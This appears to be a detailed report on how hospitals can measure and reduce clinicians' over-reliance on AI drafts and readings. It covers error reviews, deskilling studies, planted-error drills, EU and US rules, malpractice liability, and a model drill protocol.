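A log would be more informative if it showed whether the doctor opened the medication list before sending advice about a drug. A doctor who never opens the list can't have checked the draft against it, unless the message screen displays it. But opening the list doesn't prove the doctor used it. In the life-support experiment, some students accepted a false diagnosis after looking at every reading they needed to disprove it.

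### Reviewing the AI's real mistakes

To find out whether doctors catch errors in AI drafts, a clinic first has to identify the errors. It could draw a random sample of answered messages and ask two clinicians to check each AI draft against the patient's record. The clinicians should judge the draft before they see what the doctor sent, so that the doctor's decision doesn't influence theirs. They then check whether any errors they found remain in the final message.

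Suppose the reviewers check 1,000 messages and 7.1% of the drafts are dangerous, as in one evaluation that AHRQ cites. If 20 of those 71 errors remain in the sent messages, the miss rate is 28% (95% confidence interval roughly 18% to 40%). At three minutes per draft, each reviewer would need 50 hours. If only one draft in 1,000 were dangerous, each reviewer would have to read about 71,000 drafts to find as many errors, which would take about 3,550 hours.

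Review therefore works best when the AI system is fairly unreliable. When the system is very accurate, planting errors takes much less work than finding enough real ones to study. A clinic could reduce the work of a review by focusing on drafts that mention drugs or urgent symptoms, but the result would apply only to those drafts.

The main advantage of this method is that the errors are real, including omissions that a drill team might not think to plant. It also uncovers mistakes that have already reached patients, so the clinic can contact those patients. Its main weakness is that it can't show whether the AI caused a particular mistake.

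Some reviews examine only the AI. The evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model compared its alerts with patient outcomes and exposed failures that hospitals had not recognised. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge a model's accuracy across a population. A hospital needs a review of the AI before it decides how much its staff should rely on the tool, but it needs a record of staff decisions to measure their actual reliance.

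### Answering before seeing the advice

Recording a doctor's answer before showing the AI's provides the unaided baseline needed to interpret a drill score. Researchers have also suggested doing this to reduce over-reliance.

The 2024 experiments by Agudo and colleagues were an early test of that idea, but the participants were members of the public, who judged invented criminal cases from witness statements. In the first experiment, 150 people judged three cases, and the AI's assessment contradicted the witnesses in one. Among people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

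The advantage didn't last. Once the people who had answered first saw the wrong assessment and could revise their verdict, only 43.2% were right, compared with 34.2% of the other group when they had the assessment in front of them. That difference could be due to chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, had a similar result, with about 30% of each group right in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

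Few people fully adopted the AI's mistake. Of the 74 who answered first in the first experiment, ten ended up agreeing with it, 32 gave the right verdict, and 32 chose the middle option, a medium probability of guilt. A clinic that counted only complete changes of mind would miss partial shifts like these. For example, a doctor who is sure that a child needs emergency care might suggest an appointment the next day after reading a reassuring draft.

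The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study kept their correct answers much more often than the public did, so the results from the public may not apply to clinicians working in their own field. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people make the decision themselves, use AI as a second opinion, and have a third party examine disagreements. This suits reading mammograms better than writing letters, because doctors would have to write the letters themselves.

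A clinic could limit the extra work by asking doctors to answer first for one message in 50. A doctor with 20 drafts a day would do this about 88 times a year, so a department of 50 doctors would produce 4,400 comparisons. About 310 of these would involve a dangerous draft at the 7.1% rate, but only four or five would if one draft in 1,000 were dangerous. The results could still understate doctors' usual reliance, because doctors would know which messages the clinic was studying.

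### Working without AI

A period without AI shows how well clinicians perform without its advice. The most widely discussed example comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that joined a trial of software for spotting polyps during colonoscopy. They introduced the software in late 2021, and it then switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI software arrived with 648 performed without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

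The software may not have caused the fall, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the records didn't give the reason for the examination in 37% of cases. They also didn't show how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and busier doctors may have worked faster.

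The centres that had found the most adenomas beforehand had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which more ordinary results tend to follow unusually high ones.

In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was also below the original 28.4%, though after adjustment the difference could be due to chance. Detection may have fallen both with and without AI because the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were hurrying. Alternatively, the doctors may have lost some skill, and the AI only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues favour AI exposure as the explanation, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already worsened.

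A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
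| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

This is evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly five percentage points to a rise of about two, so it includes a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the years-long study, which could have hidden a loss, and some performed fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the final phase. The trial also counted polyps by the doctor's own estimate of their size, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas and cancers.

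The two studies also differed in that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced, though improvement with experience could again have hidden an effect.

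AI-free periods can harm patients. In the randomised trial where AI helped doctors find more adenomas, doctors working without it would have missed them in about 14 more patients per 100. The harm may be much smaller in everyday practice, where many observational studies have found no benefit from AI. A clinic would also need about 800 colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%. That is far more than one doctor performs in a few months.

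### Loss of skill and deference to wrong advice

The Polish study looked at colonoscopies done with the AI off, when doctors had no advice to follow, so any loss of skill would be a different problem from following bad advice. In a letter that shares the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, an immediate failure of judgement, from a slower change in which clinicians practise a task less because a tool reliably does it. They argue that the slower change is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills staff need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it.

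In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

A clinic that ran only drills could confuse over-reliance with lost knowledge. Suppose 90 of 100 doctors would avoid ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin if they wrote the reply alone, but 50 of the 100 accept a draft that recommends it. About ten would have made the mistake anyway, so the draft misled roughly 40 of the 90 who knew better, or 44%. Some years later, after the doctors have written few replies themselves, only 60 would avoid ibuprofen alone, and 50 still accept the draft. The draft now misleads about ten of the 60, or 17%. The miss rate is still 50%, and over-reliance appears to have fallen only because fewer doctors know to avoid ibuprofen.

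AI-free days can help measure deference as well as skill if the AI still reads every scan. A hospital could store the AI's readings but hide them from radiologists on randomly chosen days. Once biopsies and later cancers had revealed which readings were wrong, the hospital could compare how often radiologists made the same mistakes as the AI when its readings were visible and when they were hidden. Cusacovich and colleagues made this comparison in simulated consultations. In real screening, it would measure deference without planted errors, but slowly. If the AI missed one cancer per 1,000 scans, the hospital would need 100,000 scans with the readings visible and 100,000 with them hidden to collect 100 of the AI's missed cancers in each group.

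### Choosing a method

These methods work better together than alone. A clinic could use its logs to see where staff depend on AI most, then review a sample of that work. If reviewers found many real errors, the clinic would have little reason to plant more just to measure reliance. If real errors were too rare to study, simulated drills would be a safer next step than live ones, which could harm patients. The ratings below are estimates because nobody appears to have compared all these methods on the same staff.

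| Method | Risk to patients | Cost | Realism | Can it detect deference? | Delay before a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage and override rates | None added | Low | High | No | Days |
| Editing and reading time | None added | Low | High | Only weak signs of it | Days to weeks |
| Review of real AI errors | None added, but missed errors have already reached patients | Moderate, or very high if errors are rare | High | Partly, because it finds missed errors but not their cause | Weeks, or years for missed cancers |
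| Answering before seeing the advice | Low, mainly from slower replies | High, because staff do the work themselves first | Moderate | Yes, though it may also reduce it | Weeks to months |
| AI-free periods | Patients lose any benefit of the AI | Moderate | High | Only if the AI keeps running unseen | Months, or years for hidden readings |
| Simulated drill | None | Moderate | Low to moderate | Yes, with an unaided comparison | Hours to weeks |
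| Live drill | Low if the safeguards work, serious if they fail | High | High | Yes, with an unaided comparison | Months to a year |

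## Who approves a drill and how its results are used

Before running a drill, a hospital has to decide whether an ethics board should review it, who authorises it, what to tell staff and patients, who can stop it and who sees the scores. Hunter and colleagues suggest who might run drills but don't discuss ethics review or consent. No law appears to cover reliance drills specifically, so a hospital has to work out how general rules on research, medical devices and AI at work apply.

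### Research or quality improvement

US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. An ethics board usually has to review research on people before it starts. Quality improvement, in which a hospital studies its own service to improve it, usually needs only internal approval. British hospitals make a similar distinction between research and service evaluation.

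By that definition, a clinic that plants the ibuprofen error to see whether its own doctors check the medication list is probably doing quality improvement. A trial that randomises clinicians at several hospitals to test whether drills work is research. Other projects are harder to classify. For example, a hospital might randomise its doctors between two email screens to decide which to buy, then publish the results because other hospitals would find them useful.

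Whether a project counts as research depends on its purpose rather than its danger. A live drill that could lead to a patient on warfarin being advised to take ibuprofen might need only a manager's signature, while a research questionnaire about doctors' opinions of AI might need an ethics board's approval. Nobody has measured how often a planted error would get past the safeguards, so the first hospitals to run live drills should ask for ethics review whatever they call the project. Evans and colleagues got ethics approval even for a study with invented patients.

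The board would have to consider both the doctors and the patients. The hospital is studying the doctors, who can consent months ahead, as the radiologists did. But the patients bear the physical risk, and a clinic can't easily ask for their consent before it alters a reply to a message they have just sent. Using an invented patient solves this problem. A simulated drill is even easier to approve because it resembles the training that hospitals already run.

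### Rules on AI and clinical safety

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between providers, mostly the companies that supply AI systems, and deployers, such as the hospitals that use them. Article 14, the design rule that Hunter and colleagues quote from a 2021 draft, applies to providers. It addresses over-reliance and also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can disregard its output.

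Under Article 26, a hospital that deploys a high-risk system must use it according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the article as amended in July 2026. These duties match the earlier text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, so the July amendment postponed them without changing them.

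Neither article applies to hospitals' high-risk systems yet. The amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, moved the date for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm CMS gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Software that reads mammograms would normally belong to this second group, while a tool that drafts emails might not count as high-risk. In *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that generative AI in primary care is often general-purpose and unregulated, unlike diagnostic AI in radiology.

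Where Article 26 does apply, a drill could help a hospital show that its overseers are competent, but the article doesn't require drills. A bad result could also create new duties, because a hospital must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend a system's use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people at risk. If a drill found that most radiologists accept a false "clear" reading, managers might argue that the problem was with the staff, but they couldn't safely assume that the hospital could keep the result private.

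The drill software could also come under the Act. The National Law Review lists AI used in employment among the standalone high-risk uses. A tool that used AI to choose errors and score individual doctors might fall into that category from December 2027, even if the email assistant it altered did not. The hospital would then have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it. It could avoid much of this difficulty by having people, rather than AI, choose the errors and count the results.

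*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains which software counts as a medical device. Software that analyses medical images does, but software that recommends a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms and test results may not if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that its purpose must include letting clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

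The legal status of some products therefore depends on an expectation that clinicians will check their output. In several of the FDA (2026) examples, a clinician should review, revise and finalise what the software produces. A drill would test whether that happens. Poor results alone probably wouldn't turn a product into a medical device, because the criterion concerns the software's intended use. But they would give reason to doubt that clinicians can use it as intended.

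The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version published on 6 January. The earlier version had removed automation bias and time pressure from the discussion of whether software merely supports a clinician, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. But the FDA now considers time pressure and the level of automation under the fourth criterion, another National Law Review article says. CITI Program, a provider of research training, says the guidance specifically warns of over-reliance in urgent settings. The guidance isn't binding, and because its purpose is to classify products, it neither requires hospitals to run drills nor gives them permission to.

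In England, the NHS clinical safety standard DCB0160 is more directly useful. It covers organisations that deploy health IT and requires an experienced, registered clinician to oversee risk assessment as clinical safety officer. The organisation records possible hazards in a log and explains in a safety case why the system is safe enough to use. A deliberately wrong draft would be a new hazard, so the officer should assess it before the first drill. Hospitals elsewhere could copy this arrangement.

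None of these rules specifies who should authorise a drill. A senior clinician responsible for patient safety is a better choice than the manager who bought the AI, because the manager may want a good result. Small clinics may have nobody suitable. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises an argument by the law professor W. Nicholson Price that many smaller or underfunded hospitals lack the staff and expertise to test AI locally. These clinics and hospitals could instead join a shared scheme of simulated cases, like the one for Dutch pharmacies.

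### Whether a planted error changes an approved device

A hospital that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider under Article 25 of the AI Act. The Act defines such a modification roughly as a change that the supplier didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The hospital would then need a quality management system, a conformity assessment and a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. The original supplier would no longer be the legal provider, but it would usually have to help the hospital comply.

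Those duties would be far too heavy for a test of one email in a thousand. Whether they apply probably depends on how the hospital produces the error. Instructing the model to mislead the doctor, as Hunter and colleagues suggest for large-scale drills, changes how the AI system behaves. The system's behavior doesn't change if a clinician edits the finished draft in the hospital's own email software. A drill that shows a radiologist an archived mammogram with a reading the drill team wrote doesn't require running the AI.

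The last two methods are less likely to count as modifying the system, but no regulator appears to have ruled on any of them. They could still conflict with the supplier's instructions for use or the hospital's contract, particularly if the false reading appears under the supplier's name. Medical device law also has rules about modified products, and unlike the AI Act's, they already apply. The FDA's guidance doesn't resolve the question for US hospitals because it doesn't cover the other requirements that apply once software counts as a device.

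A hospital should therefore get the supplier's written agreement and keep planted errors outside the model.

### Telling staff and patients

A hospital should warn its doctors that it plants errors and tell them what happens to their scores. Once Article 26 applies, employers will have to inform workers who are subject to high-risk AI at work, but it's unclear whether this covers doctors who use a diagnostic tool or only those whom an AI system evaluates.

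Doctors who have been told about a drill haven't necessarily consented to it. A junior doctor whose employer asks for a signature may not feel free to refuse, so the hospital should offer a simulated drill as an alternative and keep managers from learning who chose it. Doctors who check drafts least might be the most likely to decline the live drill, which would make the department look better than it is. The hospital can at least report how many declined.

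The AI Act gives patients less protection here than they might expect, because its duty to inform people about AI-assisted decisions covers only systems on the standalone list, which would usually exclude a mammogram reader approved as a medical device. A clinic could publish a notice saying that it sometimes puts deliberate mistakes into AI drafts and blocks them before they reach patients. A clinic that wouldn't want its patients to read that notice shouldn't plant errors in draft replies to them. Individually warning the patient with the sore knee would be more honest, but it might alarm her, and she might give the test away by mentioning it to the doctor.

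If a planted error reaches a patient, the clinic should tell the patient promptly and admit that the error was deliberate. Calling it an AI mistake would be false and would make the tool look less reliable than it is.

Doctors can suspend drills for a busy afternoon, but they can't stop a drill they don't know is under way. Someone who knows about the drill should therefore be on duty throughout, with the power to end it and restore the AI's original advice. The head of the department should also be able to call off drills without giving a reason.

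### Should clinicians be the safeguard?

Hunter and colleagues would first warn and retrain people who fail drills, but several patient safety experts would start with how the work is designed. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that hospitals can't depend on clinicians' vigilance, and propose design strategies to make that vigilance more effective. Toro-Tobon and colleagues go further, arguing that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already working at the limits of their time and attention.

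Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research centre at MedStar Health, bases a similar argument on the simulated inbox. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) reports him saying that 75% of doctors missed the error, though that figure is for the ketoacidosis message alone. Ratwani says the purpose wasn't to catch the doctors out. He thinks people in general are bad at watching for rare faults, so a hospital shouldn't assume that clinician review is always a safeguard.

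The disagreement is partly about whether training works. If a few drills lastingly improved doctors' ability to catch errors, warnings and courses would be worthwhile. But phishing training and practice with faulty aids have produced only modest, narrow gains. This suggests that training individuals would not work well as the main remedy, though nobody has tested it with reliance drills.

But the critics haven't shown that clinician review is useless. Doctors who miss two-thirds of dangerous drafts still keep the other third from reaching patients. In the short term, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited roles and support them with training and monitoring. In the longer term, he wants regulators to test whether AI is safe with little clinical oversight and experts to audit random samples of its work.

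In the warfarin case, a clinic could redesign the work so that the patient's safety depends less on the doctor's concentration. The email software could check each drug in a draft against the patient's medication list and hold any reply that recommends a dangerous combination. If that wasn't possible, the screen could show the list beside the draft. The clinic could also turn off AI drafting for messages that mention urgent symptoms. The doctor would still review the replies.

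Ratwani also wants to test the technology repeatedly. He bases this idea on an evaluation tool from the Leapfrog Group, a US organisation that rates hospital safety. Hospitals using the tool enter unsafe orders for invented patients to see whether their prescribing software raises a warning. This resembles a drill, but it tests the software instead of the staff. A clinic could likewise start by testing whether its email system would catch the ibuprofen error, and then test whether a tired doctor would.

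### Testing a workflow instead of a person

Supporters could reply that drills need not judge individuals. Some of the evidence that vigilance fails came from an experiment with planted errors, and a hospital could use the same method to find weak points in its own procedures. Ordinary reporting won't find all of these weak points. MedStar staff can report that AI was involved in a safety problem, but Ratwani calls this a weak solution because they may not realise that the AI caused it.

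Suppose a hospital wants to know whether doctors catch more wrong drugs when the medication list appears beside the draft. Fifty doctors could each answer four invented messages, each with a planted error, two on the old screen and two on the new one, giving 100 results per screen. If the new screen cut the miss rate from 60% to 40%, the hospital would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the results were independent. Nobody would need to know how any particular doctor had done to make this comparison.

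This answers much of the criticism, but it is a stronger argument for simulated drills than for live ones. Even if doctors are unusually careful in a simulation, the comparison can be fair as long as they are about equally careful with both screens. A live drill has an advantage mainly when a hospital needs to know how doctors behave under real pressure, such as at the end of a long clinic.

Hunter and colleagues would correct over-reliance by sending people on a course after repeated misses, which requires a named record of those misses. This conflicts with a promise to assess only the workflow. A manager may want to use the record in an appraisal, even if the hospital introduced drills to improve its software. The promise is therefore hard to believe unless the hospital prevents managers from seeing individual scores.

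Anonymous results also have a drawback, because a department's average could hide a doctor who endangers patients by sending every draft unread. Scores from a handful of drills are too uncertain for ranking doctors, but if a doctor missed nine planted errors out of nine, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation. A senior clinician could sensibly respond by reviewing a sample of that doctor's real messages. Any further action would depend on the doctor's care of patients rather than the drill score.

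Responsibility for fixing a problem should go to whoever can fix it. The American Medical Association (AMA) takes this approach in a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions, released in October 2026. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that providers should assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The framework isn't binding and wasn't written for drills. If it were applied to a planted error that reached a patient, though, most of the responsibility would fall on the hospital, because it chose the error and controlled the release block, while the doctor didn't know that the draft had been altered.

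### How liability may reward deference

Clinicians also have to consider what happens if a patient sues. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, researchers from Brown University, Penn State and Seton Hall asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in invented malpractice cases, in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a problem in the chest.

The researchers varied whether AI was involved and whether it had found the abnormality. Some participants also learned the AI's error rate, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In the same team's second study, published in March 2026, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. The radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag, in one version, and both before and after seeing the AI's result in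 the other. The table combines the results for the brain bleed.

| What the AI and the radiologist did | Mock jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| 2025 study: no AI | Just over 56% |
| 2025 study: AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| 2025 study: AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often it misses abnormalities | About 33% |
| 2025 study: AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| 2026 study: AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once | Nearly 75% |
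| 2026 study: AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan twice | 53% |

The exact figure for the case where the AI found the bleed comes from *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, a November Axios article (Bettelheim, 2026). The article also reports that 78.7% sided with the patient's family when the radiologist had rejected a correct AI warning of lung cancer.

These results give a radiologist a reason to defer to the AI. Suppose the AI flags a scan that looks normal to the radiologist. If the radiologist overrules the flag and is wrong, a jury may be harsher than if there had been no AI. If the radiologist accepts the flag and it is false, the patient has an unnecessary test, which can cause anxiety and cost money but is much less likely to end in a lawsuit. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow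 lowers medical liability perception* that patients bear the consequences of this caution.

Telling jurors about the AI's errors reduced the effect. In one condition, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, jurors learned that the AI was wrong in 1% of the scans it called clear. In another, they learned that half of its warnings were false. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people are more sympathetic once they know that AI is fallible. The first condition has another possible explanation. If an AI that rarely misses a bleed had also missed this one, jurors might reasonably conclude that the bleed was hard to see.

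The second study suggests that the order of work also matters. The gap between one reading and two was about 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33 if the groups were equal in size. The study didn't investigate the reason, but jurors may have thought the second radiologist took more care. Reading first without AI would also give the hospital an unaided answer for comparison, but the extra time could reduce the savings that led it to buy the AI.

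Neither study shows what real juries would do. Participants read short descriptions without hearing witnesses or lawyers, and Penn State notes that most malpractice cases settle out of court. Both studies also covered only missed abnormalities, not cases where a doctor followed wrong advice, like the one who sends the ibuprofen draft.

Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors against claims, warns that doctors could face allegations of negligence if they reject good AI advice, and could become the obvious target for a claim if they follow bad advice (Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*). Toro-Tobon and colleagues give the example of an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is harmless when the AI flags it as possible cancer. Following the AI could lead to unnecessary treatment, but rejecting its advice could leave the doctor liable for a delayed diagnosis.

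Drills would address only one side of this dilemma, since they penalise only the acceptance of AI errors. A radiologist who became warier after several drills might reject more correct warnings, and the mock jurors were harshest in those cases. A hospital that asks its staff to challenge AI should support those who do so for sound clinical reasons but turn out to be wrong. It could also have staff record their reasons when they make the challenge.

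In November 2026 the AMA voted to seek laws protecting doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. It also wants vendors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. Ratwani likewise calls for shared responsibility, because contracts for electronic records have usually protected the vendor and left the hospital with the risk. These are proposals, so a hospital planning a drill now has to work with existing law.

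### Could drill scores be used in court?

A patient's lawyer would have good reasons to ask for drill results. Suppose a doctor missed four planted drug errors and later sent a real patient advice with the same kind of error. The lawyer could present the misses as evidence of careless habits, or use the department's results to argue that the hospital knew its doctors overlooked such errors and did nothing. The second argument may be stronger, because department results are more reliable than individual scores.

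A hospital might also want to use the results in its own defence, to show that it had looked for a problem and fixed it. A doctor might use them to show that most colleagues missed similar errors. This could affect jurors in the same way as the AI's error rate did, though nobody has tested it. A common mistake can still be negligent.

Whether a court would see the scores depends on the country and on how the hospital collected them. In the United States, federal law protects some information that hospitals gather for patient safety organisations, and many states protect peer reviews of doctors. Both protections have exceptions, and no court appears to have decided whether they cover reliance drills. Bettelheim reports few precedents even on how AI affects malpractice liability. A hospital should take legal advice before the first drill and shouldn't promise staff complete confidentiality.

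Collecting little data would be safer than relying on deleting results quickly. Where Article 26 applies, a hospital generally has to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, and destroying records after a patient complains could look like concealment. The drill team could record only that a doctor missed a wrong drug on the old screen, give that doctor immediate feedback, and store the result under a code that managers can't link to the doctor.

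Secrecy would also be bad for patients. If lawyers advised a hospital to hide a high miss rate, other hospitals using the same tool wouldn't learn of the problem. Publishing results for whole departments, without names, would protect staff better than publishing individual scores and would still let other hospitals learn what went wrong.

### A model protocol for one hospital

The protocol below is based on the evidence and rules discussed so far. No hospital has tested it, and its numerical limits are suggestions. It assumes that 50 doctors each review about 40 AI-drafted replies a day.

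1. The hospital writes down the question it wants to answer, such as whether doctors catch wrong drugs more often when the medication list is on screen. It also says what it would change in response to each possible result.
2. Two clinicians check a random sample of 1,000 real drafts. If dangerous errors are common, the hospital fixes the tool or withdraws it, and plants nothing.
3. If errors are rare, the doctors take a simulated drill during paid working time. Each answers eight invented messages, four with a planted error and four with a sound draft, divided equally between the old screen and the new one. A separate group of similar doctors answers the same messages without drafts, to show which errors people would make alone.
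4. The hospital makes any changes to the screen or the workflow that the results support, then repeats the simulation with different errors. It considers a live drill only if an important question remains that a simulation can't answer.
5. For a live drill, the medical director gives written authorisation after an ethics board has reviewed the plan. A clinical safety officer outside the drill team assesses the hazards, and the supplier agrees in writing to the method. Staff and patient representatives can raise objections, which the director must answer before the drill starts.
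6. The hospital tells doctors about the purpose, approximate frequency and use of scores, and offers the simulated drill to anyone who declines. It publishes a notice for patients.
7. The live drill lasts six months and uses invented patients, at a rate of about one message per 1,000 drafts. This would produce about 220 tests. The team writes the errors outside the AI model, a second clinician checks each one, and a release block that has passed testing prevents any reply or order from leaving the system.
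8. A named clinician on duty can stop a drill at once. The hospital pauses the programme during staff shortages and ends it if planted advice reaches a real patient or a real patient's record. It also pauses if doctors reject two percentage points more of the sound drafts than before, or if their reports of real AI errors fall by a fifth.
9. Doctors get an immediate private explanation, including when they catch the error. The drill team holds the key to their coded results, and managers see only department totals. The hospital doesn't use scores for pay, appraisal or discipline. If someone misses nearly every error, a senior clinician outside that doctor's line of management reviews a sample of his or her real messages.
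10. After six months the programme stops unless the medical director and the ethics board renew it. The hospital publishes the miss rate, the false rejection rate, the number of doctors who declined and any harm, along with the changes it made to the software or the work.
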